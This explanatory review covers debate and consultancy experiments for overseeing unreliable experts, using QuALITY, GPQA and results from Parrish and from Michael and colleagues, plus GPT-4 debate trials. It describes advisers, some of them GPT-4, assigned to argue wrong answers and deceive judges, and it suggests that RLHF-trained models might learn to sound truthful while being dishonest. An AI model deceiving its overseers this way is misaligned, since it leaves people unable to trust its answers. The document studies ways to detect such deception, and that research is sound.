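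A judge who never sees the story can't search it for the answer, however practiced they are, but they also can't tell a real event from an invented one. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was true. Experiments with hidden texts therefore need a program that marks which quotations are genuine.

A genuine quotation can supply information the judge lacks, because a judge who reads a single sentence that contains the deciding fact knows what the debater knows. But a quotation may not help a judge who can't follow the reasoning. Someone who doesn't know the mathematics could read every line of a proof and still not see which step fails.

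This problem arises even with short stories. Khan and colleagues read the debates in which people had chosen the wrong answer. In 26 per cent of them, the right answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14 per cent it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Those cases are the closest QuALITY comes to a gap in reasoning, and they are a minority of the mistakes.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is the standard source of questions that a judge lacks the expertise to check. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, who designed them so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Specialists in the relevant field scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting errors they later identified. Skilled people from outside the field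 scored 34 per cent, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

A subset called GPQA Diamond contains the 198 questions that both specialist reviewers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Selecting questions this way makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes questions on which specialists disagree, which are often the ones laypeople most need help with.

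When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39 per cent, only slightly better than the non-specialists. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 95.45 per cent, in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results, last updated on 1 September 2026. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, dropped it from its main index on 4 September because the best models could no longer be told apart by their scores.

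Given these scores, a leading model can no longer serve as an ignorant judge on GPQA, because it can answer nearly all the questions itself. People without training in the subject still can't check the answers, so they can still be the judges, and the debaters can now be models that know the subject. When Khan and colleagues tried debates on GPQA with earlier models, they had the impression that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively. That should no longer be a problem. But judges with web access could now ask an AI system for the answer, so experimenters would have to block such systems to preserve the knowledge gap between judges and debaters.

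**A weaker judge.** Khan and colleagues also tried using a judge that was less capable than the debaters, without hiding any information from it. GPT-4 debated in front of Claude 2 on tasks such as MMLU. Claude 2 was no more accurate after reading the debates than when it answered alone. The team suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments to benefit from them.

They also removed the gap between debaters and judge by using GPT-4 for both roles. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate was less accurate than the best method of having GPT-4 answer directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

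Khan and colleagues conclude that, for models up to GPT-4-Turbo, debate was useful only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. A judge who cannot read the story has to rely on the debaters, while a judge who can work on the problem alone may ignore them. This supports Irving's doubts about reasoning tasks. However, the models tested are several generations old, and Khan and colleagues recommended trying a weaker judge again with newer models.

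**Unfamiliar topics.** Experimenters can also choose subjects that few people have studied, as Recchia and colleagues did with Lojban. A dataset from 2026 does the same with science topics. This is the most natural of the five designs because experimenters don't have to hide any text or set a time limit, but it is also the hardest to control. Some judges will know a related subject, and all of them learn as they read. When the judge is a model, a topic that few people know may still be familiar to it.

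### When the answer key is ambiguous

All of these designs depend on a correct answer key. For their debates, Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, but some of the answers in the key were still doubtful. They also left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, since a single quotation might have settled them.

To see how doubtful, they asked debaters after each debate to rate the keyed answer from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). Debaters chose 3, meaning that the answer was completely ambiguous or arguable, 10 per cent of the time. They chose 2 in 1 per cent of cases and 1 in 2 per cent. If a judge has an even chance of matching the key on an ambiguous question and always misses when the key is wrong, the highest accuracy to expect is

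100 − (10 / 2) − 1 − 2 = 92 per cent

Michael and colleagues give the ceiling as about 92.5 per cent, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. Judges in the human debates scored 84 per cent, about 8 points below this ceiling and 16 below a perfect score.

The estimate is rough because people who have just defended one answer in a debate aren't neutral raters. Other evidence suggests a similar limit. The new readers in Pang and colleagues' check matched the key on 89.1 per cent of hard questions, without the extra filtering. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a model judge with the full text also scored 92.5 per cent.

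Judges can score above the ceiling if they guess what the question writer meant. Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose the answer that the writer had marked as correct, and explained to everyone how the questions were made. In ambiguous cases, the judge therefore had to work out what the writer had in mind and what mistakes they might have made. Suppose the story showed Syme both hoping for a reward and drifting through life without a plan. Both answers would be partly true, and quotations could support either. The judge would have to decide which one the question writer considered the main reason.

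Pang and colleagues classified a random sample of 500 QuALITY questions and found that 27.8 per cent required interpretation or an understanding of symbolism. One asks how the reader thinks a character named Meredith feels about the rest of the crew.

When people ask an AI system their own questions, skill at guessing a test writer's intentions doesn't help. If a question is ambiguous, the best answer depends on why the person is asking, and Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might need to find that out before committing to an answer. Some of the errors recorded in these debates may also have come from mistakes in the answer key, as with the physics calculations. Of the human debates that judges got wrong, 13 per cent involved a question with a false premise or an answer marked correct that was plainly wrong.

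Stricter filtering would remove more of these questions, but it would also remove some strong distractors, because the wrong options that are easiest to defend often contain some truth.

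## Written arguments for a right and a wrong answer

In a debate experiment, a tempting wrong answer is useful only if someone argues for it. In the best-known explanation datasets published before 2022, the writers knew the correct answer and explained only why it was correct. Parrish and colleagues paid people to argue for a right and a wrong answer to the same question, then measured whether judges chose the right answer more often after reading both arguments.

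### Explanations of the correct answer

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. They told online workers whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and asked them to explain why. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained that these contradict each other because holding a stick means using your hands.

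These explanations nearly always reveal the answer. Camburu and colleagues trained a program to predict how the two sentences were related using only the explanation, and it was right 96.83 per cent of the time.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a dataset of written explanations for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Workers saw each question with its correct answer marked and wrote why that answer was the most appropriate. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the answer is "have fun", and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. In the first version of the dataset, 58 per cent of the explanations contained the correct answer.

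Many of the explanations are poor. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports that in a later version of CoS-E the phrase "rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times, each about 5 per cent of the total. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,221 of the explanations by hand and found that 88 per cent added no background knowledge and about half gave away the answer.

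A later dataset, ECQA, uses the same questions, but its writers also explained why each wrong option was wrong. These explanations contain more information and give away the answer more often. In a test by Sun and colleagues, people who read only an explanation, without the question, picked the right option for 43 per cent of the CoS-E explanations and 78 per cent of the ECQA ones. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* that a small language model answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly by itself and 99 per cent with the ECQA explanations.

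Researchers built these datasets mainly to train models. The datasets can't show whether people can tell a sound explanation from a misleading one, because a judge who agreed with every explanation would nearly always be right. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, the model's accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent, well below the baseline of 50 per cent.

### Collecting arguments for both sides

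Parrish and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a freelancing website, for people to write arguments about their two-option QuALITY questions, and received 112 applications. Shortlisted applicants read a passage and wrote ten practice arguments. Two of the researchers rated the arguments for how convincing they were, how useful their quotations were and how closely a judge would have to read them, and the team hired the 14 best writers.

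A writer read a whole text and argued for one of the two options on each question. Arguments could be up to 500 characters, or roughly 80 to 90 words. The writer also attached one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each and referred to them by number in the argument.

About half of the options assigned to each writer were correct. The researchers did not tell writers which ones, though someone who had read the story could often work it out. Writers saw the official answer only later, with feedback on how judges had voted. In e-SNLI and CoS-E, by contrast, workers learned the answer first and then justified it.

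Writers earned $18 per passage, plus a bonus for each judge who chose the answer the writer had defended. The bonus was $0.10 if that answer was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, because it is harder to argue well for a wrong answer. Five judges voted on each question at this stage, so the most an argument could earn in bonuses was $0.50 for a right answer and $2.50 for a wrong one.

If judges choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, a writer can expect a bonus of 7 cents per judge for defending a right answer and 15 cents for defending a wrong one. The expected bonuses are equal only when judges are right five times in six. The higher expected bonus gave writers good reason to work hard on the wrong answers. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per passage, which brought writers' pay to about $21 an hour.

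The released dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 passages. Half of the arguments are for right answers, and each argument has an average of 2.4 snippets. Yao and colleagues give the sizes and average lengths of the older datasets, which are much larger.

| Dataset | Questions or pairs | What the writers defended | Length of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | about 569,000 | The correct answer | 16 tokens on average |
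| CoS-E, later version | about 11,000 | The correct answer | 9 tokens on average |
| ECQA | about 10,900 | The correct answer, with reasons against the others | 64 tokens on average |
| Single-turn debate | about 1,470 | One right and one wrong answer | Up to 500 characters, plus snippets |

### The space pilot's gold watch

Parrish and colleagues print one example in full. It comes from *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), a science fiction story about Si Pond, the world's only trained space pilot, who retires at 30. His superiors give him a banquet and a gold watch, hoping to persuade him to stay, but he goes to Manhattan to celebrate. In the Kudos Room, an exclusive hotel bar, a woman notices his space pin and recognizes him.

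The question is what showed that Si was humble. The right answer is that he didn't realize he would be considered a celebrity in the Kudos Room, and the wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at the banquet.

The writer defending the right answer argued that Si idealized the Kudos Room, and quoted a line about his dreaming of such places while alone in his spacecraft. The writer added that Si seemed surprised when the woman recognized him, and that he was as star-struck by her as she was by him.

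The writer defending the wrong answer argued that Si didn't care about symbols of prestige such as gold watches and wanted only enough money for necessities. The snippets show that he did not share his superiors' standards, chose to retire on a limited income, and would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" than a watch.

That last snippet stops mid-sentence, just before the story says that Si would have preferred a few shares to add to his portfolio. The whole sentence has about 224 characters, so it would have fitted within the limit. A few paragraphs later, still at the banquet, Si "was grinning inwardly" because he had enough money to retire and his superiors could do nothing about it. This is hard to reconcile with humility, but neither writer quoted it.

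The right answer also has weaknesses, and someone arguing against it could have quoted two passages. In the first, Si attaches his space pin carefully before going out because "a bit of prestige didn't hurt". In the second, the woman asks about the pin, and he tells her that nobody can wear one without having flown at least to the Moon.

The two writers worked independently, so neither could point out what the other had left out. The judge had to find the missing half of the sentence in a story of several thousand words without help.

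### Judging in 90 seconds

Parrish and colleagues recruited 194 judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All had scored at least 90 per cent on a short reading test. Judges could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked. They then started a timer and had 90 seconds with the passage. When the time ran out, everything disappeared except the question and options, and they had 30 more seconds to choose.

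In the three conditions, judges saw the passage alone, the passage with both sides' snippets, or the passage with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the passage, so a judge who doubted the gold-watch quotation could have clicked on it and read the rest of the sentence.

Each judge worked in all three conditions, in random order, but never saw the same question twice. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Judges earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right, and they learned the correct answer straight away. About one question in ten was an easy attention check. The median judge got 88.9 per cent of these right, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the main results.

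The paper shows overall accuracy only in a chart, but an appendix gives percentages broken down by whether QuALITY's hurried readers, its unhurried readers or both had found the distractor tempting. Both groups had found it tempting for about half of the questions.

| Who found the distractor tempting | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
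| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised judges' accuracy by between 4 and 10 percentage points. In all three groups, judges who also had the arguments were slightly less accurate than judges who had only the snippets, and Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect.

The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a benefit from the arguments if they had helped as much as the snippets did. If half of the released questions had distractors that tempted both groups of readers, each accuracy figure for those questions is based on roughly 2,200 judgements. If those judgements are independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is a little under three points. Snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 points, which is well outside that margin, while arguments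 lowered it by 1.6 points, which is within it.

### What swayed the judges

Judges slightly preferred longer arguments. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, relative to judges who saw only the passage. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so this preference would not have helped judges pick the right answer.

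The number of snippets mattered more. When judges also saw the arguments, each extra snippet raised an answer's share by 4.2 points, so a writer who used three snippets instead of one would gain about eight points by this estimate. When judges saw only snippets, each extra one raised the share by 2.8 points. Counting snippets is a sensible shortcut if right answers have more text to support them, but writers can often find three sentences to quote for a wrong answer too, as the gold-watch argument shows.

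The researchers also looked for words that distinguished successful arguments from unsuccessful ones, but found no clear pattern. The most common words were "earth", "time", "people", "ship" and "planet", regardless of how many judges an argument had convinced.

Afterwards, 91 of the judges filled in a paid survey. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after being misled too often, and 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Parrish and colleagues call distrust a logical and perhaps desirable response to arguments that are wrong half the time, but they had not meant people to ignore the arguments altogether.

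This distrust would have hidden some, but not most, of any benefit from the arguments. If 23 per cent of judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained five points from them, average accuracy would still have risen by almost four points. Judges who said they read the arguments were also no more accurate than those who said they ignored them, so the survey gives no sign that reading them helped. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not.

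### Adding counter-arguments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022), published six months after the single-turn paper, tested whether adding replies would help judges. A new group of writers attacked the existing arguments. Each counter-argument answered one argument and could include new snippets. When arguing for the right answer, writers earned $0.20 for each judge who chose it. When arguing for the wrong answer, they earned $0.75 for each judge who chose it or declined to choose.

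One question is about the main concern of an alien spaceship that has trapped a group of people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer replaces the master with bounty hunters. The original argument for the wrong answer is based on a quote in which the ship says its "masters" will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and on the claim that these masters are probably bounty hunters. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it includes a quote in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

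This reply gives a judge what was missing in the gold watch case. The new quotation explains what the masters want, and a judge can search the passage for the words "bounty hunters" in a few seconds. The opposing reply is weaker, saying that the masters are likely to be bounty hunters and quoting a comparison of the captives to rabbits in a snare.

The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 of 144 applicants and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot. They raised the time limit for each judgement from 90 seconds to five minutes. Judges made one judgement after seeing the first arguments and snippets, and another after seeing the counter-arguments and their snippets. For comparison, they judged other questions with only the passage and snippets. They could consult the passage throughout.

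### Paying judges to abstain

In the single-turn experiment, judges had to choose an answer even if they had no idea which was right. In the follow-up, they used a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on either side showed increasing confidence in one of the answers. Each position had its own reward and penalty.

At first, abstaining paid $0.15. Leaning slightly towards an answer paid $0.30 if it was right and cost $0.05 if it was wrong. If a judge has probability p of being right, the expected payment for leaning is

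0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.35p − 0.05

This is more than $0.15 when p is above 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57 per cent. To earn the most, a judge should therefore have abstained below that level of confidence and leaned above it. The same calculation gives the confidence at which each stronger position becomes the best choice.

After two rounds, the researchers found that judges were more confident than expected. In a survey, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. The researchers then changed the payments to make abstaining more attractive.

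| Slider position | Weak incentive: right / wrong | Best choice above | Strong incentive: right / wrong | Best choice above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | $0.15 | – | $0.20 | – |
| Slightly confident | $0.30 / −$0.05 | 57% | $0.35 / −$0.17 | 71% |
| Moderately confident | $0.45 / −$0.30 | 63% | $0.40 / −$0.33 | 76% |
| Completely confident | $0.60 / −$0.60 | 67% | $0.45 / −$0.55 | 81% |

Parrish and colleagues compared the strategies in steps of five points, so they report the thresholds for answering at all as 60 and 75 per cent.

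The final judgements came out as follows, with abstentions left out of the figures for false trust.

| Final judgement | Right | Wrong | Abstained | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive, snippets only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 19% |
| Weak incentive, with arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 22% |
| Strong incentive, snippets only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 17% |
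| Strong incentive, with arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 17% |

Arguments again did not help judges. With the weak incentive, judges who read them were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often, and more of their mistakes were confident. With the strong incentive, false trust was the same with and without arguments. When abstentions were excluded, neither the arguments nor the incentives had a significant effect on accuracy.

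The counter-arguments made no visible difference either. Under the weak incentive, judges who saw arguments were right 72.8 per cent of the time before reading the counter-arguments and 72.2 per cent afterwards. Under the strong incentive, their accuracy rose from 60.6 to 64.7 per cent. But judges who saw only the snippets improved by nearly as much, from 63.3 to 66.7 per cent, so the counter-arguments probably didn't cause the rise.

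This experiment is weaker evidence than the single-turn one because it had so few judges. The statistics reported for the confidence ratings imply that only 13 people were included in that analysis. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real benefit or harm of a few points.

The effect of the strong incentive is also hard to interpret. When the researchers changed the payments, they also told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. Judges also had more practice by then. They clearly abstained more after these changes, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the advice.

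### Why the arguments did not help

After the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed to help judges because neither side could respond to the other. The follow-up counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Each side replied only once and judges could not ask questions, so nobody could raise an argument's main weakness later if the reply missed it. The replies also came from people who had not written the original arguments.

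Poor writing doesn't seem to have been the problem. The researchers rated all the arguments and counter-arguments for four passages on a ten-point scale, by whether they could think of a more convincing case. Average scores ranged from 7.1 for counter-arguments on the wrong side to 7.9 for those on the right side. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The researchers were rating their own dataset, but the results suggest that most writers did what they were asked.

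Time pressure is a more obvious possible explanation. Two arguments of the maximum length come to about 170 words, which take around 40 seconds to read. Yet in the single-turn experiment, the median judge spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one without. Judges must have either skimmed the arguments or read them and spent less time on the snippets and the passage.

Longer time limits did not fix this. In pilots for the single-turn experiment, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy, and extra time helped most when judges had only the passage. The follow-up allowed five minutes, and the result was the same. When the selected judges had no time limit in the pilot, they typically spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and 56 on the counter-arguments, so five minutes should have been enough to read everything they were shown. It was not enough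 to read the whole story, which judges might need to do to tell which argument represented it fairly.

Some of the questions may not suit a debate between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers read a sample of the arguments and noticed two kinds of question. In the first kind, one answer is clearly right and the other is false, so writers defending the right answer could point to facts in the story, while their opponents had to lie or take facts out of context. The second kind asks for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. The arguments on these questions seemed more evenly matched, because both answers could be correct and one was only better or more complete. The question about Si's humility looks like the second kind.

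If this were the whole explanation, arguments should help with factual questions but not with interpretive ones. Neither experiment was designed to compare the two. Debate can still help on this dataset despite its interpretive questions. A year later, judges in live debates run by Michael and colleagues scored 84 per cent on QuALITY questions, compared with 74 per cent for judges who heard from a single adviser.

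The evidence for an answer may also be spread across a story. A reader may come to see a character as humble from many small details of tone and wording, none convincing alone. Suppose ten passages each make the right answer 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one. Together they give odds of nearly 14 to 1, so someone who starts undecided and reads all ten should end up about 93 per cent confident. A judge who sees only three of them, the most a writer could quote, would reach only 69 per cent. If the opponent quotes three equally suggestive passages for the other answer, the judge's confidence returns to 50 per cent.

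The writer could claim that seven more passages point the same way, but the judge would have to take this on trust. The judge would also need to know that the passages were separate evidence and not repeats of the same hint. Neither experiment tested how often this happens. According to QuALITY's raters, most of the hard questions don't depend on much of the text, so scattered evidence probably accounts for a minority of the mistakes.

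Both experiments compared judges who had snippets and arguments with judges who had only snippets. The people who wrote the arguments had also picked the snippets to support their side, so judges with only snippets already had most of the evidence from the debate, along with links to the right places in the story. The experiments therefore tested whether the written arguments helped judges who already had that evidence.

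In the single-turn experiment, judges who had the arguments and quotations as well as the passage scored 71.7 per cent on questions whose distractors had tempted both groups of readers, against 68.0 per cent for judges who had only the passage. This small improvement seems to have come from the quotations. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one adviser, not with quotations alone, and their judges never saw the story, so their positive result is compatible with these null results.

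Parrish and colleagues describe the single-turn experiment as a case study with a limited scope, and say it is not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of showing people both sides. They expect explanations to help with some tasks under some conditions. They released the arguments and judgements for other researchers to use, with the eventual aim of training models to explain why an answer might be right and to cite evidence for it. They also ask whether it is a mistake to show people arguments known to be misleading, and reply that question-answering systems already produce false explanations, which may do more harm when nobody warns the reader.

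The follow-up makes the stronger claim that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions and may even be harmful when judges have little reason to abstain, though it could still help with highly technical tasks. The evidence for harm is weak because the difference was two or three points and not statistically significant. There is better evidence that short written arguments don't add much to well-chosen quotations, since this result appeared in both experiments, which had different judges and very different time limits.

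## Live debates between people, compared with a single adviser

Judges in the 2022 experiments read finished arguments and could not question the people who wrote them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran live debates in which judges could ask questions and debaters had to keep defending their answers for as long as the judge wanted. The judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates between people and 74 per cent of the sessions with a single adviser.

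### How a debate worked

The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

Each debate was about a hard QuALITY question with one right and one wrong option. The debaters had read the story and could consult it throughout, but the judge never saw it.

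1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge replied with questions or comments and new probabilities, which the debaters could see.
4. The judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round. In later rounds the debaters spoke one after the other.

A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were exact. It also held back both speeches until the second was ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

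The team chose these rules after a round of pilots. Simultaneous openings forced a dishonest debater to invent a case before seeing the honest debater's. In pilots where judges could not speak, debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been.

### The judge's score

At the end of a debate, the judge received the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The best possible score is 0, for a judge who is certain and right after the first round. A judge who gives the right answer 80 per cent after three extra rounds scores log₂(0.8) − 0.15, or about −0.47. A judge who stays at 50 per cent and stops at once scores −1, and one who is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6.

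This formula rewards judges for reporting what they believe. A judge who is 80 per cent sure and says so can expect an average score of −0.72, before any penalty for length. Claiming to be 99 per cent sure would lower the average to −1.34, because the formula heavily penalises the occasional confident mistake.

The penalty gives judges a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to help. For a judge who is 90 per cent confident, an extra round is worth the penalty if it raises that confidence by about two percentage points. Without a penalty, judges could ask for quotations until they had read most of the story.

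Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The score did not include a penalty for length, because a penalty might have led debaters who expected to lose to try to lose quickly. Scores counted only towards leaderboards, and judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored.

### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy to find out what the second debater adds. In consultancy, the judge still sees both answers but talks to only one adviser, the consultant, who has read the story and argues for an answer chosen at random. The consultant can write 1,500 characters per round, with 500 of quotation, the same limits as a round of debate.

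Consultancy represents a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both, no opponent points out mistakes to the person judging. A dishonest consultant deliberately tries to sound truthful, and a model might learn to do the same through training.

The consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. A trained model may be right more often than that, but the even split makes the comparison with debate fair, because in both formats the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer.

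### Results of 413 sessions

The team also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. The judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
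| Average judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The published percentages imply that judges were wrong in 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. The data are compatible with a benefit from debate of between almost nothing and about 21 percentage points.

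Judges also differed widely in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90 per cent.

Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68 per cent of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters wrote more in each round. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so judges had only about 11 per cent less to read. Debates used much less evidence, revealing 3.5 per cent of an average story compared with 5.8 per cent in consultancies.

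Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88 per cent of the time with the honest ones. Judges therefore did about as well with an honest consultant as with two debaters, and much worse with a dishonest one.

How much a second debater helps should therefore depend on how often the adviser is wrong. If these two rates stayed the same, consultancy would match debate's 84 per cent once the adviser was right about 86 per cent of the time. But the rates would probably change, because judges who expected an honest adviser might ask fewer questions.

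Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but only 74 per cent of the time when it defended a right one. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer, and its replies to questions about the other answer often revealed that the other answer was right. When it defended a right answer, its replies gave no such clear sign of which answer was right, so judges may have continued to doubt it.

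Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, and less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. The evidence is weak because accuracy in neither GPT-4 format differed significantly from accuracy in either human format. GPT-4 may also have been bad at lying because its developers had trained it to be honest. It debated poorly in other ways too. For example, 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3 per cent for people. Later debates between stronger models give a better test.

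Calibration error was lowest in human debates. It measures the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy, with final judgements grouped into confidence bands of ten percentage points. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95 per cent confident were right only 88 per cent of the time. Below 90 per cent confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies.

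Confident mistakes and long sessions also explain why judges in consultancies averaged a score of −1.24 despite being right 74 per cent of the time. They would have scored higher by reporting 50 per cent confidence and ending the session immediately.

Michael and colleagues did not assign sessions to the four conditions fully at random. They began collecting human debates in February 2023, developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 to their software in July. Participants joined and left during those months. By the time consultancy began, many judges had more practice at judging but little with consultancy itself, so the timing could have favoured either debate or consultancy.

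Debate still had a significant advantage (p = 0.0487) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges. The model cannot remove the effect of changes over time. Some sessions also shared a story or even a question, though the team found little sign that the choice of either strongly affected judges' accuracy.

### Why judges made mistakes

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong. A session could have several labels. The table shows some of them:

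| What went wrong | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other debater | 0% | 21% |
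| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 4% | 8% |

In a consultancy, only the judge can challenge a dishonest consultant. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or for evidence against the other answer. Consultants learned they could say the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

Some mistakes in debates look easy to prevent. If the judge stops after the opening statements, neither debater has a chance to expose a lie. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the opening statements and whenever the judge switches which side they favor.

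They also expect more skilled debaters to leave out less evidence, but such debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. The researchers labelled only the sessions that judges got wrong, where mistakes by the honest side are easiest to see. When a judge chose correctly, the dishonest debater may have missed a better lie, and the table does not count those cases. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' high accuracy may partly reflect such missed chances. These are hard to identify because someone would have to invent the better lie and guess whether it would have worked.

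Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, was also cautious about improving on 84 per cent. In the slides for his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he describes the experiment as an intensive effort over many months and warns that there may be few easy gains left on QuALITY.

### What the transcripts contain

New York University's archive holds the data as a single 19.41-megabyte file, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023). The transcripts printed in the paper include the story's title, the question, both answers and every speech, with numbers beside each quotation giving its position in the story. They also include the probability the judge assigned to each answer after each round, so other researchers can see which round changed a judge's mind as well as the final verdict.

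Participants also filled in a form after each session. Debaters rated how much evidence the story offered each side and how well each debater had used it. Judges rated how compelling each side's evidence was and how sound their own reasoning had been.

Michael and colleagues print four sessions on one question, chosen because debate worked and consultancy failed. In the story, *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The question is why he does this. According to the answer key, he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

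In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the dishonest debater's answer a 70 per cent chance of being right. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car so that they would be blamed. The judge noticed that this happened after the sale and that the dishonest debater had not disputed it. The debate ended after three rounds with the judge 99 per cent sure of the right answer, for a score of about −0.11.

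In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line about the United States. The judge asked what someone arguing for the other answer would quote. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with weapons, but left out the invoice in the stolen car. The consultant had earlier quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but the judge had no way to know why it mattered. After 11 rounds, the judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still gave the wrong answer a 60 per cent probability. The score was about −1.82.

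Both GPT-4 debaters relied on the line about the United States and kept repeating it. The debater defending the wrong answer also quoted the passage about the invoice in the car, which supports the other side. After four rounds, the judge was still at 50 per cent.

### Why the result differs from the earlier ones

Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from written arguments on questions from the same dataset. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

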